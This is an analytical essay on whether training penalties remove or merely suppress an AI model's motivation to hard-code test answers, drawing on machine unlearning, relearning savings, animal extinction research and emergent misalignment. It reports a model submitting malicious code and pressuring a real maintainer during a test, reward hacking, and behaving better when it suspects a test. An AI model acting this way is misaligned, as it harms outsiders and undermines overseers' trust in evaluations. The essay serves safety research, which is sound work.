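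Refusals in the language model OLMo-3 seem to depend on a fairly crude signal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied increasingly large portions of the model's representation of moral content from one request to a matched one and measured how much its decisions changed. Moral judgments kept changing as the portion grew, whereas refusals responded to a single direction related to harm and then hardly changed. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the representation of moral content. Llama's refusals drew on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

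So to avoid X, a network needs a representation that covers X, but it need not be detailed enough to plan X. But a crude detector is more likely to miss X in an unfamiliar form, as in the last row of the first table. The premise that avoiding X requires representing X gets stronger the more reliably the network must avoid X without being overcautious.

### From recognizing to producing

Even a detailed representation of X might be useful only for recognizing X. Many people can tell when a violin is out of tune but can't play one. If a network used separate parts to recognize X and to produce X, changing how it uses the recognition part would not make it produce X.

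*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the most directly relevant study. It used harmful and harmless requests, including some of each that a model refused and some that it accepted. At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting, the activations clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

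That pattern could also arise if the model's judgment of what was harmful changed between the two positions. To check, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. When they pushed the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the model's answer switched from no to yes. When they pushed along the refusal direction, which on its own makes the model refuse, the answer usually stayed no. Fine-tuning the model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harm.

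Later work supports the same conclusion. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes a refusal in its late layers, along nearly perpendicular directions. When Reblitz-Richardson disabled the refusal direction in OLMo-3, refusals on the test requests fell from 25% to zero, but the score for moral judgment hardly differed (0.73 versus 0.75).

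These experiments separate recognizing harm from refusing, though, while the premise is about recognizing X and producing it. If anything, they support the worry, because the connection between detecting harm and avoiding it seems weak, and a model can lose it while still understanding harm. Li and colleagues' steering is more relevant. They chose where to intervene by how well a probe could detect toxicity in existing text, and the intervention changed how toxic the model's own text was. So, at least for toxicity, the model uses some of the same representation for reading and writing. They steered only away from toxicity, so they didn't test whether steering toward it with the same representation would work as well.

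*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an accidental reversal. The researchers trained a reward model, a network that learns from human ratings to score text, and used its scores to train a language model to continue passages in a positive tone. They told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a term that keeps the model close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever passage it was given. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

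The signal meant to discourage this text had become a precise guide to producing it. But the detector was a separate network, and the language model learned to produce the text only through a full training run. A small change to the code therefore required a much larger change to the weights. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a result closer to a small change. Fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven others. The reversal was more complete than when the same data was used to train the underlying language model, so in that case a network's ratings were easier to reverse than its behavior.

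Whether a change is "small" therefore depends on how we measure it. In the equation, flipping the sign of m turns an averse network into one that seeks out chances to hard-code. But if we measure how much m has to change, the averse network is further from seeking those chances than the indifferent one, because going from −5 to 5 is twice as far as going from 0 to 5. Both networks already have a working detector and the skill to use it. So if a detector is dangerous, indifference is no safer than aversion, and by this measure it is less safe.

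### A short distance is not a motive

A locksmith has the knowledge to be a very good burglar, and a few bad months could supply the motive. We don't conclude from this that locksmiths have a suppressed urge to burgle.

The premise that X is removed only if no small change brings it back doesn't account for this difference. A little training might get a coding model to hard-code test answers regardless of whether an earlier penalty shrank its push toward full marks or only cancelled it. By the premise's standard, the penalty removed nothing in either case. An equally capable coding model that never had the push would also be counted as having it, so the standard doesn't measure motivation.

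The premise is much more reasonable as a standard for capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly this test, and their filtered models did well on it. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a skilled network that avoids X by recognizing it will usually still have most of what it needs to do X. That matters to anyone worried about later training or tampering. But it doesn't follow that anything in the network currently pushes toward X, so reliable avoidance is compatible with the motivation having been removed.

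### Recognizing harm and causing it anyway

The argument also assumes that a network with a representation of X will use it to avoid X. An incident in July 2026 showed that it might not. AISI was testing the ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reports no real-world harm.

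Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. Five of the six other models they tested this way also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the question was only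 whether the maintainer was real.

The model could work out the answer when asked, which rules out simple ignorance. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly forbade the attack, and Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 samples. That is still too many, but the instruction worked in the other 22, which is roughly what we would expect from a network that can recognize X but doesn't count it against a plan unless told to.

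Another possibility is that the recognition occurs when someone asks for it but often not during the task. The models' written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the equation, d would be close to 1 when someone asks the question and close to 0 otherwise, so even a strong aversion would have little effect when nobody asks.

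In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although real programmers also use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a push to complete the task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect. If they are right, the equation leaves out a dependence between u and d. The stronger the push toward a plan, the less the network registers what is wrong with it, so a detector that works well on neutral questions could fail when the push is strong.

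The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. These two models seem to have held back for different reasons. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. In the replay of the original incident, GPT-5.5 often attacked and Opus 5.5 did not, as we would expect if only Opus 5.5 was averse to attacking. But stated reasons are not a dependable guide. Claude Opus 5 also mostly cited harm or the limits of the task and delivered malicious code in only 1% of the scenarios, yet it often attacked in the replay. Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, so it may have held back because it recognized a test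 as much as because it recognized the harm.

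## As if it had never been learned: comparison with a network that never had it

We can test whether a penalty removed a coding model's motivation to hard-code by comparing the penalized network with one that never had the motivation. We need the comparison because a little training can get a capable model to hard-code even if it never had a motivation to. If we can't tell the two networks apart, nothing that matters of the motivation is left.

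Research on machine unlearning compares the altered network with one that never learned the material. The field grew out of legal rights to have personal data deleted, which are hard to apply to a network that has already learned from the data. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, the unlearned network should be indistinguishable from one produced by the same training procedure without the data to be forgotten. Exact unlearning retrains the network on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights directly, because retraining a large model is usually too expensive.

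"Indistinguishable" could mean that the two networks have the same weights, produce the same outputs, or respond in the same way to further training. The same motivation can count as removed under one of these meanings and only suppressed under another.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a network's weights can't define unlearning, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

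Thudi and colleagues start their argument with a single training step. The algorithm usually averages the changes that each example in a batch would produce. If one example would raise a weight by 0.3 and another by 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2. Two other examples that would each raise it by 0.2 produce the same step. A developer who has promised to delete the first example could therefore leave the network alone and edit the training record, replacing each batch that contains the example. Every step in the new record would still lead to the next set of weights, but the deleted example would no longer appear. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

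With many weights, an exact match is harder to find, but large batches help. Let σ² be the variance of the change that one example produces, summed over all the weights. The chance that the average change over b examples differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most

σ²/(bε²)

As the batch size b grows, nearly every batch produces almost the same step, so one batch can replace another. Thudi and colleagues consider a developer who can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples. They prove that almost any dataset is part of a larger one whose training steps a completely separate dataset can reproduce to within any error above zero. In a small test on handwritten digits with batches of 1,000, their forged steps came within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded weights. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure, and that an outside auditor must be able to check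 that procedure.

Later work found that forgeries are easier to catch than this suggests. Even an honest record doesn't reproduce perfectly, because processors add numbers in varying orders and round them differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi et al., 2024) compared these errors with those from existing forging methods. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones. Replacing only one example in a batch produced errors from ten to nearly 100,000 times larger. An auditor can use this gap to detect forgeries, but an error threshold based on one type of processor could reject an honest record made on another.

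Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that the volume of data points that could imitate a given example to within ε is at most proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, reducing ε tenfold shrinks this bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger would almost never find such a point by chance, and a point built on purpose would probably look unusual. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic framework for verifying unlearning, with defenses against two known forging methods.

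These replies make a false record easier to catch, but the auditor still needs a record because the finished weights alone don't show which data produced them.

A network's history matters a lot to someone who wants their data deleted, but it matters less for a motivation. Two networks with the same weights give the same outputs on every input and change in the same way under the same further training. If one had learned from hard-coding episodes and the other hadn't, it would be strange to say that only the first has the motivation. So Thudi and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to define the removal of a motivation by the network's history. A network with a different history can still be a useful benchmark, if we can decide which one to use.

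### Which network never had the motivation?

A request to delete personal data comes with a list of the examples to remove, but a motivation has no such list. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who want to remove a capability use examples that demonstrate it, which don't have to come from the original training data. We could collect episodes of hard-coding in the same way. But a network retrained without those episodes might still learn the motivation to get full marks from essays scored by a flawed grader, or from stories about students who game their exams. A penalty that left the motivation untouched could then perfectly meet the standard of matching the retrained network.

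We could instead define the comparison network by the result, as an otherwise similar network that lacks the push. This avoids the problem of other sources, but choosing such a network requires an independent test for the push. If we had that test, we could apply it directly to the penalized network.

Chance is another difficulty. Suppose developers train ten networks without any flawed coding graders, using a different random seed each time, and three of them acquire the motivation anyway. "As if it had never seen those episodes" then describes a network with a 30% chance of having the motivation. These figures are invented, but Dixit and colleagues note that even minor changes to training data can produce qualitatively different models.

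The random seed can also make two networks look different when their histories are the same. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, planned to treat models with different histories as equivalent if a standard measure of the distance between their answers fell below 0.03. Models with the same history but different seeds were at least 0.040 apart, so they would have failed the test too. A fair comparison needs several networks that never had the motivation, and a difference between them and the penalized network is meaningful only if it exceeds the differences among them.

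### Relearning speed

Networks that behave alike may still respond differently to further training. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in people born in Korea and adopted into Swedish or Dutch families, who typically remember no Korean but relearn its sound contrasts faster than people who never heard the language as children.

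Researchers noticed similar effects in early neural networks. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut described a network in which each connection had one weight that changed slowly and one that changed quickly. After later training had blurred a set of associations, retraining on a few of them brought back the rest. Zhou notes that savings also helped qualify early claims that new learning erases what a network learned before.

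To use relearning speed as a test of removal, developers would train the penalized network and the comparison network to hard-code, and measure how quickly each learns. If the penalized network is faster, something has survived the penalty. A model with two factors shows why that something need not be a motivation. Let the drive toward hard-coding be

s = a·b

where b is how strongly the network detects a weak grader, and a is how strongly this detection pushes it toward hard-coding. A training signal of size g raises a by ηgb and b by ηga, where η is the learning rate. The drive therefore rises by about ηg(a² + b²), so its initial relearning rate is proportional to a² + b².

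A network with a = 0 and b = 1 has a drive of 0, and one with a = b = 0.1 has a drive of 0.01, so they behave almost identically. But their initial relearning rates are 1 and 0.02, so the network with no drive starts to relearn 50 times faster. The table also shows how many steps each network needs to reach a drive of 0.5 when the target is 1, the loss is (s − 1)²/2 and η is 0.1.

| a (push) | b (detector) | Drive | Initial rate | Steps to a drive of 0.5 |
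|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 24 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 31 |

The gap between the first two networks narrows from 50-fold to 4-fold because the second network speeds up as its factors grow. The size of the savings therefore depends on when we measure them.

A penalty could produce either of the first two networks, depending on the starting values of a and b. Gradient descent with small steps keeps b² − a² fixed. If both factors start at 1, they shrink together and pass through 0.1. If a starts at 1 and b at 1.41, training ends with a = 0 and b = 1.

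Suppose that b also serves useful abilities, such as auditing graders. A network that never had the motivation could then also have a = 0 and b = 1, and it would learn the motivation exactly as fast as the penalized network in the first row relearns it. If the developers instead compared the penalized network with one that is bad at detecting weak graders, as in the last row, they would find that the penalized network takes 6 steps and the other takes 31. They might conclude that the penalty had only hidden the motivation, although the entire advantage comes from the detector. This mistake is easy to make, because a network that has never trained with flawed graders may well be worse at spotting them. The comparison network needs to lack the motivation and have the same abilities as the penalized one.

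### Two students with the same teacher

Lee and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on networks that behave alike but relearn at different speeds. They trained a *reference* model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an *oracle* with the same architecture on the English alone. They wanted to remove Korean from the reference model and compare the result with the oracle.

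They then trained two students to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started as the reference model, and the other started with random weights. The difference between each student's outputs and the oracle's fell close to zero. Judged only by their outputs on these kinds of text, both students were now equivalent to a network that had never learned Korean.

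When the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the student that started as the reference model learned it much faster than the other two. The student that started with random weights learned at close to the oracle's speed. The researchers found the same pattern at every learning rate they tried, and in a second experiment where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

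The two students' outputs were nearly the same, so something else in the first student must have sped up its relearning. In the two-factor model, training that only has to match outputs can stop as soon as a reaches 0, even if b is still large. A network that starts from random weights has no b left over from earlier training.

Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, because training one means filtering the whole dataset and starting again. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the reference model, then distilled the result by training a randomly initialized student to copy it. The students relearned much more slowly than the models they copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the original unlearning had gone badly, as with one method that left arithmetic models with 62% accuracy on addition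 and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper method called UNDO. It starts from the unlearned weights, damages them, and then repairs the network by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)·(unlearned weights) + αβ·(random noise)

where α controls how much damage the network suffers and β the size of the noise. Higher values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. For Korean, the benefit grew roughly in line with the cost, whereas for arithmetic it became meaningful only at an α of about 0.55 or more. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

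UNDO also slowed relearning in a larger model with 2 billion parameters, from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. But the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

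The two-factor model suggests that the damage slows relearning. With α = 0.6 and no noise, the damage leaves a at 0 and reduces b from 1 to 0.4, which lowers the initial relearning rate from 1 to 0.16. If no other ability uses b, the repair leaves it at 0.4. If auditing depends on b, the repair restores it, and relearning becomes fast again. That wouldn't be a failure, because a network that could audit graders but never had the motivation would also learn it quickly.

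Distillation may be less effective at leaving behind a motivation than at leaving behind a skill such as Korean. Copying only English text does little to help a student network learn Korean, but a student that copies honest programs could learn to aim either at solving the problem or at passing a sound grader, since both aims lead to the same programs. Distillation might therefore rebuild the push toward full marks from honest work.

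### What do the savings belong to?

To distinguish a surviving motivation from a useful ability, we need comparison networks that have the ability but not the motivation. Two studies of ordinary forgetting used such controls, although neither involved a penalty.

Plantinga and colleagues imitated international adoption in speech recognition models. They trained a model on German, then switched it abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word was 25.9%, hardly better than the 25.4% it scored with the audio shuffled. But across their experiments, models switched this way relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never encountered it.

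To check whether some of this advantage came from general experience with related sounds, the researchers also trained models on a related language before the switch, such as English instead of German. The models that had learned the lost language itself still relearned it faster. Replacing a model's earliest layers with those of a model that had not been "adopted" removed much of the advantage. In probes, traces of the first language were also strongest in these layers, which come before the ones that best distinguish individual speech sounds. The advantage thus came partly from the specific language, but mostly from low-level features rather than from an intact ability to recognize German.

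Zhou used a finer control for invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One group of small language models learned the fact, a second saw the name and the answer but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the models then learned about 3,000 other facts, until much of the first group's advantage had faded. When Zhou then taught every model the correct fact, the first group learned it faster, saving about 18% of the updates that a new fact needed. Learning a wrong answer first gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question probably doesn't explain the savings. However, the first group had only partly forgotten the fact. The savings remained positive after adjusting for the knowledge that still showed in the models' answers, but these adjustments can't rule out every remaining difference.

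Developers could design a similar experiment for hard-coding. One group of networks would get full marks for hard-coding when the grader is weak. Another would see the same graders and programs, with no reward linking them. A third would be rewarded for reporting weak graders. After hard-coding is penalized, all three groups should still be able to detect weak graders and write hard-coded programs. If only the first group relearned hard-coding unusually fast, some of the connection between detecting a weak grader and exploiting it would probably have survived the penalty.

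### When a network relearns too slowly

A treated network can also relearn more slowly than one that never had the behavior. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) used unlearning to stop one image-generating network from producing the digit 1 and another from producing faces that its dataset labels male. They then trained each network on 20 images from the forgotten category for 50 steps and measured how much more often that category appeared. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained only on the other images.

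| Unlearned category | Increase in treated networks, as a share of the comparison network's |
|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0% to 32% |
| Male faces | 133% to 153% |

The unlearning methods were mostly the same in both cases, but the results were opposite. Each figure comes from one run and 128 generated images, so small differences between methods mean little. Gradient ascent scored 0%, but it had completely ruined the network's images. The methods that kept the digits recognizable scored only 26% to 29%, so image damage can't explain the whole result.

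Mandal and Gottwald plausibly take the slow relearning of the digit as a sign that the networks had really forgotten it. But by the counterfactual standard, these networks don't match one that never saw the digit. Unlearning may have shrunk features that the comparison network kept because other digits use them. In the two-factor model, the network with a = b = 0.1 relearns four times more slowly than one with no drive and an intact detector, even though it still has a little of the drive.

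Strong suppression could also cause slow relearning. Suppose a penalty leaves the original push at 2 and builds a counter-push of −9 that depends on the prompt format used in training. Retraining in that format must raise the drive from −7, so hard-coding takes a long time to return. In a different format, the drive is still 2. Judged by relearning speed, this network would look safer than one that never had the motivation, and the developers would find the intact push only by changing the format.

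### Recovery from harmless data

Retraining a network on the forgotten material can't cleanly show what survived, because it also teaches the material again. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores nearly all of a model's original performance. In one experiment, for two of the unlearning methods, retraining on the forgotten examples restored accuracy on them to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. Without a comparison network that never learned the material, we can't tell how much of the recovery is new learning. Xu and colleagues also retrained models on other material. Performance still recovered, but more slowly.

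Recovery from data that doesn't contain the forgotten answer is stronger evidence. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, although the descriptions didn't include it. In another experiment, training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry reversed the unlearning of business questions.

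Training on related topics lost most of its advantage in bringing back forgotten material when Yoon and colleagues used the same number of training steps for each dataset and recorded the best recovery at any point. The earlier benchmark that had shown this advantage used different numbers of steps for different datasets. On the Harry Potter material, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as related text.

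They then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more. They made a Llama model unlearn ten invented authors and asked it for the authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test questions. The second set restored more names with all three unlearning methods they tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored no names, while the similarly worded questions restored some after a few updates.

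This fits the two-weight model. If the context feature is the wording "What is the full name of the author", training on other questions with that wording could weaken the counter-push and uncover the old answer. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, names came back much less often, which also fits the model.

A similar test could avoid one weakness of using relearning speed to look for a motivation, which is that rewarding a network for hard-coding gives it a reason to hard-code whether or not it had one before. Developers could instead train both the penalized network and the comparison networks on honest solutions to problems with sound graders, which wouldn't give them that reason. If only the penalized network began to hard-code again, the new training probably uncovered something that the penalty had left behind. Developers would still need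 the comparison networks because a network could easily come up with hard-coding by itself, although it couldn't guess an invented author's name. If hard-coding didn't return, the training might have had the wrong form, like the questions about where the authors were born.

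## Whether the behavior returns when conditions change

Retraining a network to find out what a penalty left behind also changes the network. Developers can instead keep the weights fixed, change the situation, and see whether the behavior returns. Psychologists have tested animals this way since Ivan Pavlov noticed that a dog which had stopped salivating at a signal could start again after a delay. Their results show that a behavior's return is much stronger evidence of suppression than its failure to return is of removal.

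### How extinguished responses come back

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then gets an electric shock. After a few pairings, it freezes whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, and the rat freezes less and less, which psychologists call extinction.

The simplest explanation is that extinction reverses the original learning. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, predicts exactly that. On each trial, it changes the strength V of the association between tone and shock by

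α(λ − V)

where α is a learning rate and λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.2, ten tones without a shock reduce V from 1 to about 0.11, and further tones wear away the rest. But according to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this prediction is wrong, because extinguished responses come back.

Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020), in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, describe several ways this happens. The rat may freeze again just because time has passed (spontaneous recovery), because it hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place (renewal), or because it gets a shock without the tone (reinstatement). If the experimenter pairs the tone and shock again, the rat also resumes freezing faster than it would learn to freeze to a new tone (rapid reacquisition).

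Spontaneous recovery and renewal are the clearest evidence that something survived extinction. The rat has learned nothing new about the tone and shock, so its freezing must depend on something it stored earlier. Reinstatement is more ambiguous, since a recent shock might make a rat freeze at any sound. To rule this out, experimenters need comparison rats that have had tones and shocks but never together. Rapid reacquisition is weak evidence for the same reason as relearning speed in networks: the test teaches the response again.

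But the behavior's return doesn't show that the whole memory survived. Vaverková and colleagues discuss a model in which the tone leads to the response through an intermediate element. Extinction weakens the link from the tone to this element but leaves the link from the element to the response mostly intact. Similarly, a penalty might weaken the coding model's link between noticing a weak grader and aiming for full marks, but not the link between that aim and hard-coding.

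A penalty is also closer to punishment than to extinction, because it adds a bad outcome instead of withholding the expected one. Punishment doesn't seem to protect against renewal either. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) reports that drug-seeking returns in a different context after punishment as well as after extinction.

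### Why the absence of a return proves little

Some researchers use these tests to tell a damaged memory from an inhibited one. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* uses renewal, on the grounds that a change of context can bring back an inhibited memory but not a damaged one. However, an inhibited response may also fail to return if the particular change doesn't lift the inhibition.

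In *Reversible Inactivation of the Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis Prevents Reinstatement*, Goode, Kim and Maren (2015) temporarily silenced a small brain region involved in stress just before testing rats. This prevented reinstatement of an extinguished fear but not renewal, so someone who tested only for reinstatement might have concluded that the fear was gone. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites findings that damage to the fornix can abolish reinstatement but leave renewal and spontaneous recovery, while damage to the hippocampus can abolish renewal but leave reinstatement.

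In the sea slug *Hermissenda*, a learned reluctance to move toward light showed neither spontaneous recovery nor reinstatement after extinction. *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda* concludes that the memory is no longer present, at least in its original form. But the researchers didn't test for renewal, because they weren't sure that this kind of learning in the slug depends on context.

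The tests in the previous paragraphs may also be incomplete. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, study resurgence, in which an extinguished action returns when a more recently rewarded alternative is no longer rewarded. An action could pass all of those tests and still return in this way.

### From inhibition to erasure in rats

An, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, looked for inhibition and erasure in the brains of rats given up to three sessions of extinction. After one session, they found all five signs of inhibition that earlier studies had reported. For example, the synapses that excite a group of inhibitory cells in the amygdala, a region central to fear, had strengthened. After further sessions the signs disappeared, but fear stayed low.

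To test whether the inhibition mattered, the experimenters used a toxin to kill many of these inhibitory cells a day after the last session. Rats that had received one session became more fearful than controls, but rats that had received several did not. Killing the cells is like deleting the counter-push v in the two-weight model. The drive returns if w is still 1, but not if w has shrunk to zero.

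An and colleagues also measured synapses that carry signals into the lateral amygdala, which conditioning strengthens.

| Rats | Synaptic strength (pA/μA) |
|---|---|
| Never conditioned | 5.28 |
| Conditioned | 8.79 |
| One extinction session | 6.71 |
| Two extinction sessions | 5.63 |
| Three extinction sessions | 4.68 |

After one session, about 59% of the increase had disappeared, so the synapses weakened while inhibition was building up, much as w and v change together in the small model. The differences between the three extinction groups were not statistically significant, so the table is weak evidence that later sessions erased more. The toxin experiment is better evidence that something else replaced inhibition.

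Other studies have found that fear can return even after many sessions. An and colleagues answer that erasing a trace in the amygdala need not erase the memory from the whole brain. They also admit that the signs of inhibition might have disappeared because a second round of inhibition suppressed them.

A memory may survive the weakening of its synapses. In *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction*, Pagani and Merlo (2019) describe an experiment in which researchers created a fear memory by pairing a shock with light pulses that stimulated inputs to the amygdala. Weakening the synapses with one pattern of light made the fear disappear, and strengthening them with another brought it back. Pagani and Merlo think that extinction combines reversible inhibition of the old memory with the formation of a new one.

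### Rewards without the cue

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, found a way to eliminate rapid reacquisition. They taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time, and measured how much the mice licked in anticipation. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar. The other heard unrewarded A tones mixed with B tones that still led to sugar half the time. Once both groups had stopped licking to A, the researchers extinguished B as well, and then restored the original rewards.

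The mice that had heard A alone started licking to it again within a few trials, much faster than they had first learned to. The mice that had kept getting sugar after B took about as long as they had the first time, and 40% of them never started again.

Jeong and colleagues explain this with a theory in which animals store how often a reward was preceded by a cue, written P(cue ← reward), and use it to work out how likely the cue is to lead to a reward:

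P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The stored value changes only when a reward arrives. The table shows the formula's results for tone A, using probabilities per trial and assuming that learning has finished.

| Training | P(A ← reward) | P(reward) | P(A) | P(A → reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both rewarded half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A alone, never rewarded | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
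| A never rewarded, B rewarded half the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mice stop licking in both kinds of extinction, but only the rewards that follow B reduce the stored value for A. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each of those rewards, the mice relearned A quickly, as the theory predicts if updating the stored value requires dopamine.

Another possibility is that A had become a signal that no reward was coming, which would be strong suppression rather than erasure. A further experiment counts against this. Mice heard A alone for five daily sessions, then only B with its usual rewards in later sessions. They never heard A during the rewarded sessions, so it could not have become such a signal there, but they still relearned A more slowly than B.

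The mice that never started licking again are harder to interpret because they may still differ from mice that never learned the association. Jeong and colleagues suggest that an animal that has unlearned an association may hesitate to act on it again. They also warn that an association may shift to a new cue rather than disappear. For example, if a clinic gives supervised doses of a drug to weaken the drug's link with the street, the clinic itself may become a trigger for craving.

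Their theory may also explain why giving rewards without the cue reinstates a response in some experiments and erases it in others. A few such rewards would raise P(reward) and bring the response back, but many would lower P(cue ← reward) and erase it.

### How far the comparison with networks goes

When several cues are present, the Rescorla-Wagner model replaces V with the sum of their strengths. The resulting rule is the same as gradient descent on the squared loss in the two-weight model, with the tone as w and the place as v. The rule therefore predicts some renewal if extinction happens in a distinctive place, because part of the change is in the strength of the place rather than the tone. This is the strongest reason to expect renewal in networks too. The other tests apply less directly to networks.

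| Change after extinction | Name in animals | Closest test of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Spontaneous recovery | None |
| The place is different | Renewal | A prompt unlike those in penalty training |
| The outcome occurs alone | Reinstatement | A prompt stating that shortcuts earn full marks |
| Cue and outcome occur together again | Rapid reacquisition | Retraining on the behavior |
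| A replacement stops paying off | Resurgence | A task on which honest solutions keep failing |

Stored weights don't change with time, so a behavior can't return just because time has passed. A prompt with a later date changes the context, so it tests renewal. Networks also have no dedicated inhibitory cells that researchers could destroy. The policy-gradient update has no term for how often rewards followed one cue rather than another. Rewarding honest work under sound graders therefore has no built-in tendency to erase a link between weak graders and hard-coding, though it could weaken or strengthen that link through shared weights.

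Networks are much easier to test than rats in one respect, because developers can give every prompt to a fresh copy of the same network. Each time a rat hears the tone without a shock, it gets more extinction training, so every test affects the next.

### Renewal in language models

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a renewal test on language models. They started from an earlier finding called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

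They studied three ways of preventing this: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable or expected. They also tested a related dataset in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching.

They then asked questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a cue from the training data. For the first three rows of the table, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string. For the last row, it was a statement that the answer was for a class.

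| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
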